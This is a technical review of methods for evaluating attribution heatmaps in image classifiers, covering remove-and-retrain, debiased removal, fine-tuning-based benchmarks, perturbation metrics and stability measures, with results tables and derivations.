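Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar images can reduce a network's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified only 0.5% of the altered images correctly. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs altered in the same way, got 63.5% right, compared with 76.7% for intact images. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came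 from the images being unfamiliar, since the remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information.

Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has three steps:

1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the mean colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
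3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered training set, and measure their accuracy on test images altered in the same way.

Lower accuracy is better, because it suggests that the method found the pixels that carry information about the class. Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes), and trained five networks for each setting. This is the average accuracy, in per cent, after they removed 90% of the pixels:

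| Pixels removed according to | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (intact images) | 66.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| Random choice | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 66.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 | 10.4 |

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels on all three datasets. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. Hooker and colleagues write that this result held at every level of removal, but their figures contain small exceptions. On Birdsnap, removing the 10% of pixels that guided backpropagation ranked highest left an accuracy of 58.5%, while removing a random 10% left 60.1%. SmoothGrad did worst. Networks that never saw the 90% of pixels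 it ranked highest still reached 65.0% on Birdsnap, almost as much as with whole images.

The two successful methods are close relatives of SmoothGrad. Where SmoothGrad averages a pixel's gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$ from the noisy copies of the image, they average the squares or take the variance:

$$\text{SmoothGrad-Squared: } \frac1n\sum_k g_k^2, \qquad \text{VarGrad: } \frac1n\sum_k g_k^2 - \Big(\frac1n\sum_k g_k\Big)^2.$$

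If a pixel's gradient swings between large positive and large negative values, these cancel out in SmoothGrad, but the pixel scores high in SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Squaring without averaging ranks pixels the same way as taking absolute values, and it lifted the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation only slightly above a random choice. Hooker and colleagues did not establish why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad gained so much, but they noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

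These results are from 2018, cover a single architecture and leave out Grad-CAM. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) included Grad-CAM in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10. When Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP ranked the pixels for removal, accuracy held up until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM did well, slightly better than InputIBA, the paper's own method. Smoothing the InputIBA maps brought them level with Grad-CAM. Smoothing a finished map uses no further information from the network, so it is odd that a faithfulness test rewards it.

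A more basic problem is that ROAR tests retrained networks, while the heatmaps explain the original one. Suppose the original network recognizes cars by their headlights alone, and a map correctly marks them. When the headlights are removed from every training image, a new network can learn to recognize cars by their wheels. Accuracy stays high, so the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide an effect in this way. They test several levels of removal, hoping to see accuracy fall sharply when the last redundant feature is removed. They also argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network.

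Their demonstration on artificial data shows how the two questions come apart. Each example has 16 features, and its label depends on whether a hidden number $z$ is positive:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}.$$

Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only four features depend on $z$. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which places the other 12 features highest. Removing those 12 lowered accuracy quickly without retraining, but with retraining accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone. They interpret the early fall as wrongly suggesting that the 12 features matter. But all 16 features share the noise term $\eta$, and a least-squares model, the kind used here, generally gives weight to the 12 features to cancel that noise. Removing them brings the noise back, so the original model did depend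 on them, while the retrained model learned to predict the label without them. ROAR correctly identifies which features carry information about the label, but here that is a misleading guide to which features the original model used.

### When the shape of the hole gives away the class

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) called this class information leakage and measured it in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. In their simplest example, a network classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. When a good map marks the object and the experimenter paints it over, the retrained network still gets the answer from the position of the paint, so accuracy doesn't fall and the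 map wrongly appears worthless.

To measure how much real masks reveal about an image's class, one study trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only black-and-white masks that marked which pixels a method would remove. With masks from Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

Rong and colleagues explain the effect with mutual information, written $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling. The accuracy of a retrained network depends closely on $I(x';C)$, which splits into three parts:

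$$I(x';C) = \underbrace{I(x';C\mid M)}_{\text{pixel values}} + \underbrace{I(M;C)}_{\text{mask}} - \underbrace{I(M;C\mid x')}_{\text{correction}}.$$

ROAR is supposed to measure the contribution of the pixel values. The correction is the information the mask would add for someone who already had the filled image. If the fill is one constant colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the correction is zero and the mask's information counts in full. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to spot pixels filled this way, and it made almost no mistakes. A fill that hides the mask makes the correction larger, ideally large enough to cancel the mask's contribution.

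ROAD ("remove and debias") is a removal test that skips retraining. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, this gives a system of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly. ROAD then adds a little random noise to hide the fill's regular pattern.

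Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10, all of them variants of Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, and computed Spearman's correlation between the rankings from different versions of the test:

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Fill from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
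| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The high values in the lower half of the table support leaving out the retraining. Without it, testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903, and the test uses the original network again. Rong and colleagues also trained over 1,000 networks for experiments on the larger photographs of Food-101, which supported the result.

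The choice of fill also changed the ranking. When the most important pixels were removed first and replaced with a constant colour, and the model was retrained, SmoothGrad ranked last among the four versions of Integrated Gradients. With the neighbour fill, it ranked first in both removal orders, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had done very well in ROAR, ranked in the bottom two.

Filling from neighbours suits scattered pixels better than large holes. Inside a large hole, the equations produce a smooth blend of the colours around the edge, which can be as unusual in the middle of a detailed photograph as a grey square. The filled pixels were much harder for the small detector network to spot than before, but not impossible.

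In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised 2026) found a bias that the new fill does not correct. They took finished heatmaps and either blurred them or replaced each score with the highest score in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Neither operation uses the image or the network, so by the data processing inequality, neither can add information about the network to the map. They tested both operations on nine kinds of map, at three levels of removal, on three datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and CUB-200 (birds). Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. The maximum filter improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76.

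Blurring may remove noise from a map, which can improve its ranking of pixels without adding information. That can't explain the results of another of their experiments, which used no map. On CUB-200, they removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, then retrained. With half the image removed, accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62% and 5%. The rectangle was placed without using any information from a network, yet 5% would look like an excellent ROAR score. VarGrad's result was 9% on Birdsnap, another collection of bird photographs, though the comparison is only rough because the data and training differ.

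Among the maps that Song and colleagues had not processed, smoother ones consistently did better. They measured smoothness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels in the mask. Total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the amount removed. The exception in the blurring experiment was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse and for which more blurring had no clear effect. Song and colleagues recommend keeping ROAR but reporting total variation next to it. Their results cast doubt on the large ROAR gains for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since methods that remove whole objects leave the kind of connected hole that improves ROAR scores.

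### Separating the fill from the order of removal

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, treated the choice of fill and the order of removal as separate decisions. They scored the reliability of fills, from plain colours to the output of image-generating models, by how far the altered images fall outside the range a network can handle. Fills with similar scores tend to produce similar rankings. They also found that when a fill makes one of the two orders of removal informative, it makes the other less so.

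Their solution is to use both orders and subtract one deletion curve from the other, as Su and Luo later did when they tested BiCAM. If painting over $k$ patches lowers the score by some amount $d_k$ just because the image looks strange, $d_k$ appears in both curves and the subtraction removes it. With this measure, the rankings became consistent across 40 ways of filling the holes. But the cancellation is only complete if the damage is the same in both orders. If a map's top patches form one compact hole and its bottom patches are scattered around the edges, the shapes alone can still raise or lower its score.

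### Fine-tuning one network for every map

ROAR trains new networks for each attribution method, using masks that come from the maps under test. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid both problems by fine-tuning a single network before they look at any heatmap. They divide each image into 16 patches and train an ordinary ImageNet network for 30 more epochs (passes through the training set), setting one randomly chosen patch to zero in half of the images. The network learns to handle both intact images and images with one missing patch, and because the patch is chosen at random, its position gives no information about the class.

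The test then removes each patch in turn and records the drop in the logit. For $N$ images and patches $p_1, \dots, p_P$, the in-domain single-deletion score is

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_m\Big(\sum_{i\in p_m} M_i(x_n),\; f_c(x_n) - f_c\big(x_{n\setminus p_m}\big)\Big),$$

where $\rho_m$ is Spearman's correlation across the patches of one image. Higher is better. Apart from the fine-tuning, this is single-deletion correlation with large patches and ranks. Since ranks ignore the size of the drops, a network that is more confident in general gains no advantage, and Hesse and colleagues use the score to compare different networks as well as different methods.

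Fine-tuning did little harm to accuracy on intact images. ResNet-50 rose from 76.1% to 76.9% and ViT-B/16 from 81.4% to 82.7%. The largest loss was 0.7 points, for a ResNet-50 without batch normalization. With one patch removed from each image, chosen to do the most damage, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, so fine-tuning had made it more robust to missing patches.

It is less certain that the fine-tuned network is still a fair substitute for the original. The two versions of ResNet-50 differed by 0.049 on average in the probability they gave the correct class, compared with 0.133 for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Their Grad-CAM maps were also much more similar than those of the two architectures. But this is weak evidence, because a fine-tuned network should resemble its original more than a different architecture does. Comparing two ResNet-50s from separate training runs would better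 show whether 0.049 is small.

#### The 23 methods

The comparison covers 19 methods on ResNet-50, two that work only on transformers, and two networks with built-in explanations. Integrated Gradients with a reference image of random pixel values did best on ResNet-50, but its score of 0.255 is still low for a correlation that can reach 1. Grad-CAM and a close variant, XGrad-CAM, both scored 0.236, Grad-CAM++ 0.213, Integrated Gradients with the usual plain reference 0.196, RISE 0.131, and the absolute value of the gradient 0.127.

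Fine-tuning changed which method came first. On the original ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.342 and Integrated Gradients with the random reference scored 0.261. After fine-tuning, Grad-CAM's score fell by about 0.1, while that of Integrated Gradients hardly changed. The full rankings before and after fine-tuning still had a correlation of 0.89, so fine-tuning affected the top of the ranking more than the general order.

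How negative scores were handled affected the results more than the choice between some of the methods. The table also shows results from an ordinary deletion test, in which Hesse and colleagues removed image patches one after another and used a network that had not been fine-tuned. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | IDSDS, signed | IDSDS, absolute | Deletion test, signed | Deletion test, absolute |
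|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random reference | 0.255 | 0.125 | 0.198 | 0.273 |
| Integrated Gradients, plain reference | 0.196 | 0.111 | 0.162 | 0.264 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.124 | 0.242 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.073 | 0.224 | 0.286 |

Earlier work recommended absolute values, and the deletion test supports this in every row. On IDSDS, absolute values roughly halve the scores of the two best methods and help only the weaker ones. Hesse and colleagues suspected that the results differ because of how far the altered image is from the one the map was computed for. They repeated the deletion test, computing a new map after each removal to keep the two images close, and the signed versions of Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient then performed best. Completeness is another reason to keep the signs for Integrated Gradients, since positive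 and negative scores within a patch should cancel. With absolute values, a patch full of noise can look important.

Hesse and colleagues found that SmoothGrad lowered the score of every method they combined it with, and they see this as agreeing with ROAR. Their results for SmoothGrad-Squared conflict with ROAR, however. Combining it with Integrated Gradients gave a score of 0.075 on IDSDS, lower than Integrated Gradients alone, but in the ROAR experiments the same combination did far better than Integrated Gradients alone on all three datasets. The difference may well arise because IDSDS always removes squares of the same size, so a map cannot score higher because the areas removed are more compact.

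The rankings were otherwise stable. Replacing the zero fill with random values or a strong blur gave correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the original ranking. Using 4 or 64 patches instead of 16 gave 0.93 and 0.90, although with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to be useful.

#### Networks that explain themselves

The best scores came from networks with explanations built into their design. BagNet-33 scores many small pieces of the image separately and averages the results, so its heatmap is just the local scores. It reached an IDSDS of 0.797. A B-cos version of ResNet-50, whose layers combine into a single linear formula for each image, reached 0.314.

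BagNet-33's impressive score is unsurprising, because removing one patch at a time works perfectly when a network simply adds up its evidence, and BagNet-33 comes close to doing that. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that such tests assume a simplified model in which each part acts independently. The test penalizes a network that relies on redundant parts, such as the two headlights in the four-patch example, because a map that marks both loses points. BagNet-33 also classifies less accurately, at 68.4% after fine-tuning compared with 76.9% for ResNet-50.

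#### Effects of network design

Hesse and colleagues then changed one feature of the network at a time and checked whether most methods' scores rose or fell. Batch normalization, which appears in the table, rescales the values inside a network to keep training steady. Bias terms are constants that a layer adds to its output.

| Change | Effect on IDSDS | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
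| ResNet with 152 layers instead of 18 | Lower | 70.6% → 78.8% |
| Wider layers in ResNet-50 | Lower for almost all methods | 76.9% → 78.5% |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalization | Higher for all methods | 76.9% → 75.1% |
| Without the remaining bias terms as well | Higher for almost all methods | 75.1% → 73.3% |
| VGG-16 instead of ResNet-50 | Higher | 76.9% → 72.1% |
| ViT-B/16 instead of ResNet-50 | Lower | 76.9% → 82.7% |

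Every change that raised the accuracy lowered the score, and vice versa. Experiments with depth, batch normalization and bias terms in VGG networks gave the same results. Computing maps from the probability instead of the logit also lowered almost every score on both ResNet-50 and VGG-16. This is partly expected, because the test measures drops in the logit.

Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM tended to do best on the networks with high scores, and Integrated Gradients with the random reference tended to do best on the networks with low scores. On ViT-B/16, Integrated Gradients with that reference tied for first with a version of LRP for transformers, while attention rollout ranked in the middle.

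Hesse and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. It could also arise if deeper networks and transformers combine evidence from more parts of the image, so that losing one patch changes the output very little. The ranking of the 16 tiny drops would then depend mostly on chance, and the score would fall even if the maps were no worse. Removing patches in groups as well as singly would help distinguish between these explanations.

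#### F-Fidelity

Zheng and colleagues (2025) extended fine-tuning in advance to larger removals in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune the network on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, without using any explanation. To test a map, they remove only a random selection of the parts it marks as important, small enough to resemble the removals used in fine-tuning. To check the metric, they made good explanations worse in controlled steps, so that the correct ranking was known. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier metrics on images, text and time series.

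Limiting how much of an image is removed does not control the shape of the removed area. A network that has learned to ignore randomly scattered holes may still react to holes clustered in one place, and removing pixels according to a compact map such as Grad-CAM's would produce such a cluster.

### Changing pixels slightly

Other researchers leave every pixel in place and change its value a little, which makes retraining unnecessary. In *EvalAttAI* (2023), Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues add a scaled copy of the heatmap to the image, over and over:

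$$x_{s+1} = x_s + \varepsilon M, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1.$$

Pixels with high scores change most, and those with scores near zero hardly change. The faster the network's accuracy falls, the better the map. Nielsen and colleagues tested six methods on CIFAR-10 and three sets of small medical images (colon tissue, skin and blood cells). They used an ordinary ResNet-18, another trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, whose weights are uncertain quantities.

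EvalAttAI starts from a problem with the older deletion and insertion metrics, which rank explanation methods in nearly opposite orders on CIFAR-10. The Spearman correlations between the two rankings are between −0.71 and −0.89 for the three networks. On the ordinary ResNet-18, Grad-CAM was the only method worse than random on deletion and the only one better than random on insertion. EvalAttAI's rankings were much steadier across networks. They were identical for the two robust networks and similar for the ordinary one, with a correlation of 0.77. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad took the first two places each time, and Grad-CAM came last.

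Nielsen and colleagues recommend the plain gradient on this basis, but the test favours it from the start. For a small step, the change in any output $f$ is

$$f(x+\varepsilon M) - f(x) \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} M_i,$$

and among all maps of the same overall size, this is largest when $M$ is proportional to the gradient. Any other method has to lose as long as the steps are small. Direction matters as well: adding the gradient of the class score should raise that score, while adding the gradient of the training error should lower it. A map that correctly shows where the evidence is, but not which way each pixel should change, has no reason to do well. Grad-CAM's last place is even less informative, because Nielsen and colleagues computed it at the first convolutional layer instead of the usual last one.

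Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, make a smaller change to the image and use the map only for its order. They begin with an adversarial attack, a deliberate change that is too small to see but makes the network less confident. On a scale from 0 to 255, the attack moves each pixel value up or down by 1, whichever increases the network's error $L$:

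$$x^{*} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\Big), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{255}.$$

They then restore the original values, starting with the pixels the map ranks highest, and measure the area under the class probability curve. With a good map, the probability should recover quickly, so a larger area is better. The images stay almost identical to ordinary photographs throughout.

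Nieradzik and colleagues tested 14 methods on 15 combinations of dataset and network. The datasets were a collection of pet photographs, a collection of chest X-rays and ImageNet. The five networks, all convolutional, were ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and RepVGG-B0. They added two control maps that don't use the network: random noise, which should rank last, and an edge detector, which should rank second to last. The final column gives the average agreement between the rankings from different combinations, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

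| Metric | Noise last (of 15) | Edge detector second to last (of 15) | Average Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 | 3 | 0.24 |
| Insertion, black start | 11 | 4 | 0.35 |
| Insertion, blurred start | 12 | 12 | 0.43 |
| Small changes | 15 | 15 | 0.47 |

Deletion did badly, with random noise scoring slightly better than Grad-CAM on average over all the combinations. The new metric was the only one to pass the control checks every time, but its rankings were hardly more consistent than those from insertion starting from a blurred image, given how widely the values of $\tau$ varied.

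SmoothGrad came first on all three datasets and the plain gradient second, and Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best map available. On insertion with a blurred start, the average scores put the same two methods twelfth and last of the 14. The construction of the attack explains much of this reversal. To a first approximation, the attack increases the error by

$$L(x^{*}) - L(x) \approx \varepsilon\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

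so restoring pixel $i$ undoes a share of the damage proportional to the size of its gradient. The quickest way to repair the image is to restore the pixels with the largest gradients first. A map made from gradients therefore has a head start, and the control maps, which use no gradients, are likely to fail whether or not the metric measures faithfulness. Nieradzik and colleagues also offer a visual check, in which their metric picks the SmoothGrad noise level that produces the most convincing picture, but a convincing picture is weak evidence of an accurate one.

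The advantage for gradients is legitimate if we want to know which pixels would change the output when their brightness shifts by one step, but we may learn little from that about whether a network needed the headlights to recognize a car.

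## Stability measured by small changes to the input

Stability tests measure how much a heatmap changes when the experimenter slightly alters the image and computes a new map with the same method and network. Removal tests instead compare a heatmap with the network's response to altered images. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) changed a photograph of a bull mastiff so little that a person can hardly see the difference. A ResNet gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it, yet the two gradient maps looked very different.

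Researchers want heatmaps to be stable for two reasons. An explanation that holds for only one exact set of pixel values explains little, and anyone who wants to apply an explanation to similar images needs it to stay roughly the same across them.

### Measuring how far the map moves

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the map $M$ by the change in the image, and look for the largest ratio among all images $x'$ within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original:

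$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \frac{\|M(x)-M(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

The local Lipschitz estimate is named after the constant that limits how fast a function can change. A low value means a stable heatmap. For data such as yes-or-no answers, where a tiny change makes no sense, each example is compared with its close neighbours in the test set instead.

Yeh and colleagues proposed max-sensitivity in the 2019 paper that introduced infidelity. It leaves out the division:

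$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \|M(x')-M(x)\|.$$

Max-sensitivity is at most the Lipschitz estimate for the same neighbourhood multiplied by the radius $r$. Its advantage is that it stays finite when the gradient jumps, as can happen in a ReLU network when a unit switches on. If the gradient jumps from 0 to 1 between two inputs 0.0002 apart, the map changes by 1, and dividing that change by the distance gives a Lipschitz ratio of 5,000. As the inputs move closer together, the ratio grows without limit while the change in the map stays at 1.

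Both formulas depend on the size of the map's scores. Suppose a map with two patches changes from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4) when the image changes by 0.1. The map moves by $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2}=0.283$, so the ratio is 2.83. Doubling every score doubles both figures, although the heatmap looks the same on screen. The table adds a second method whose scores are ten times smaller and whose two patches swap places.

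| Measure | (0.8, 0.2) → (0.6, 0.4) | Same map, doubled | (0.08, 0.02) → (0.02, 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved | 0.283 | 0.566 | 0.085 |
| Lipschitz ratio | 2.83 | 5.66 | 0.85 |
| Distance divided by size of original map | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.03 |
| Size of the patch-by-patch relative changes | 1.03 | 1.03 | 3.09 |

The second method reversed the order of the patches but still looks more stable on the first two measures, an error that the other two correct. Yeh and colleagues avoid this error in their experiments by scaling every map to length 1 before comparing, which also gives 0.34 and 1.03 here. The software library tint divides by the size of the original map. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare the raw ratio across methods and don't describe any such scaling, so some of the differences they found may come from the units of the maps.

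### Dividing by the change in the network

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the Lipschitz ratio takes for granted that a network treats similar inputs alike. In a small trained network, they found nearly identical inputs that received the same class but produced very different values in the hidden layer. They argue that a map should change in such a case, since its job is to describe the network's behaviour. They therefore propose three metrics with the same numerator and different denominators:

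$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{M(x)-M(x')}{M(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(D(x,x'),\,\epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

- **Relative input stability** uses the relative change in the input, $D=\left\|\frac{x-x'}{x}\right\|$.
- **Relative representation stability** uses the relative change in a hidden layer's values $h$, $D=\left\|\frac{h(x)-h(x')}{h(x)}\right\|$.
- **Relative output stability** uses the plain change in the logits $f$, $D=\|f(x)-f(x')\|$.

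The divisions inside the norms are done separately for each feature, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ keeps the denominator above zero. The calculation includes only inputs $x'$ that have the same predicted class as the original input. Despite the metrics' names, a high value means an unstable map.

For any one changed image the denominator is the same for every attribution method, so it cannot affect their order. It affects the ranking because each metric takes a maximum over many changed images, and the denominator helps to decide which of them counts. Suppose two changed images differ from the original by the same relative amount, 0.1, but the second moves the logits ten times as far:

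| Changed image | Change in logits | Relative change, method P | Relative change, method Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Second | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Method Q looks more stable than method P on relative input stability (5 versus 9, where lower is more stable), but less stable on relative output stability (3 versus 2). The ranking reverses because P's heatmaps change a lot only when the network's output also changes a lot, and relative output stability divides by the change in the logits, which lowers P's score.

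Agarwal and colleagues compared six methods and a random control on three tables of personal data: German credit records, US bail decisions and census incomes. They took 100 test cases from each table and made 50 slightly altered copies of each case. SmoothGrad was the most stable method on the representation and output metrics, ahead of the others by 12.7% on average. The models were logistic regressions and neural networks with one hidden layer, so the result may not hold for image classifiers.

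The formula also exaggerates small changes in heatmap scores near zero. If a patch's score goes from 0.01 to 0.03 while its neighbour stays at 0.8, the patch-by-patch relative change is 2, about twice that of the map that went from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4). Most scores in a typical heatmap are near zero, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets many of them to exactly zero, which makes their relative change undefined. Black pixels cause the same problem in the denominator of relative input stability. Dividing by the size of the whole map, as in the third row of the earlier table, would avoid the problem with heatmap scores.

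### Maps that change while the prediction holds

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017, *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*) tested how much a heatmap can change while the predicted class stays the same. They made small changes to 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly, and computed heatmaps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a person, and SqueezeNet kept the same label for all of them with about the same confidence.

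When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted each pixel value up or down by 8, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the heatmap stayed in the top 1,000. Two unrelated maps of a 224-by-224 image would share about 2%, so a good deal of the original map survived. They also report that the noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mostly disturbed small areas. A viewer might therefore notice little change in a heatmap even when the overlap score is low.

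Changes designed to disrupt the map had much larger effects. In some examples, the bright region moved from the object to the background. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt but still vulnerable.

Their explanation is curvature. For a small change $\delta$ to the image, the gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla f_c(x+\delta) - \nabla f_c(x) \approx H\delta,$$

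where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. In a linear model $H$ is zero and the gradient map never changes. A deep network bends in many directions, and an image has many thousands of pixels whose small effects can add up. The maps for CIFAR-10's much smaller images were harder to disrupt, which fits this account, although Ghorbani and colleagues also used a different network for them.

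### Estimating a maximum from samples

The Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity both require finding the worst case in a neighbourhood that contains too many images to check. Yeh and colleagues draw random images from the neighbourhood and report the largest change they find. If the method gives the same map each time, this estimate can be too low but never too high.

The error depends on how rare the large changes are. If 1% of the neighbourhood produces a large change, $n$ random samples miss all of it with probability $0.99^n$. The default settings of common software and the settings in Yeh and colleagues' experiments differ enough to matter:

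| Source | Samples | Size of the change | Chance of missing the rarest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum default | 10 | 0.02 | 90% |
| Yeh and colleagues | 50 | 0.1 | 61% |
| Quantus default | 200 | 0.2 | 13% |

Captum is a library for computing explanations, and Quantus is one for evaluating them. For the same method and network, max-sensitivity will usually be lower when computed with Captum than with Quantus, because Captum draws fewer samples and changes the image less. Drawing more samples brings the estimate closer to the true maximum, but it may still fall far short because the input space has many thousands of dimensions. Ghorbani and colleagues designed changes that altered the heatmaps much more than random noise of the same size did, so random sampling poorly estimates the worst case.

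The error can also differ between methods. A few samples capture nearly the full range of a map that drifts steadily, but they may miss the jump in a map that rarely jumps, making it look stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a search that concentrates on promising candidates, with 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to compute. A shorter search should make a method look more stable, but they found LIME and SHAP generally less stable than the gradient-based methods, and LIME did especially badly on MNIST digits.

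Randomness in the explanation method, however, can inflate its measured instability. LIME draws random subsets of regions, so two runs on the same image can give different maps. Taking the maximum over many runs selects the largest difference, and the Lipschitz estimate then divides it by the size of the input change, which is very small. Computing the map several times for the unchanged image would show how much of the measured instability comes from this randomness.

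### Smoothing and faithfulness

SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, is the obvious remedy for an unstable map. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves a limit on how fast its maps can change. If $G$ is the largest size of the network's gradient and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives the limit

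$$\|M(x)-M(x')\|_2 \le \frac{G}{2\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|_2.$$

Doubling the noise halves the limit. With enough noise, the limit approaches zero and the map becomes nearly the same for every image, so it is stable but not informative.

Yeh and colleagues argue that a moderate amount of smoothing can improve stability and faithfulness together. Their smoothed map is a weighted average of the maps at nearby points $z$, with weights $k(x,z)$ that add up to 1:

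$$M_k(x) = \int M(z)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

Its max-sensitivity cannot exceed the average max-sensitivity of the maps that go into it, because the distance between two averages is at most the average of the distances. The result for infidelity, the squared error between the drops a map predicts and the measured ones, is less obvious:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(M_k,x) \le \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(M,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

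$C_1$ is small if the true drop varies little between neighbouring images compared with the maps' errors, and $C_2$ is small if those errors cancel when averaged. If two neighbouring maps miss the drop by +3 and −3, each has a squared error of 9, but their average has none. With $C_1=0.01$, the theorem guarantees that the averaged map has lower infidelity than the neighbourhood's average if $C_2$ is below 0.8. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for $C_1$ up to about 0.71, but the factor in front of the integral turns negative once $C_1$ passes 0.25, so the bound can be useful only below that.

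They illustrate the idea with a function of two inputs that climbs like a staircase. At (20, 11.9), its value is 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that the second input has no effect. At (20, 12.1), the gradient is (0, 1). Raising the second input from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the output by 2. The gradient at the starting point predicts no increase, while the smoothed gradient, (0.5, 0.5), predicts an increase of 2. In this example, the smoothed map is both more stable and more accurate.

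The experiments used 50 images from each of three datasets. In the table, the arrow shows the effect of applying SmoothGrad, and lower values are better throughout. Each map is multiplied by the pixel values, so the first row corresponds to Input×Gradient.

| Map | MNIST max-sensitivity | MNIST infidelity | CIFAR-10 max-sensitivity | CIFAR-10 infidelity | ImageNet max-sensitivity | ImageNet infidelity |
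|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
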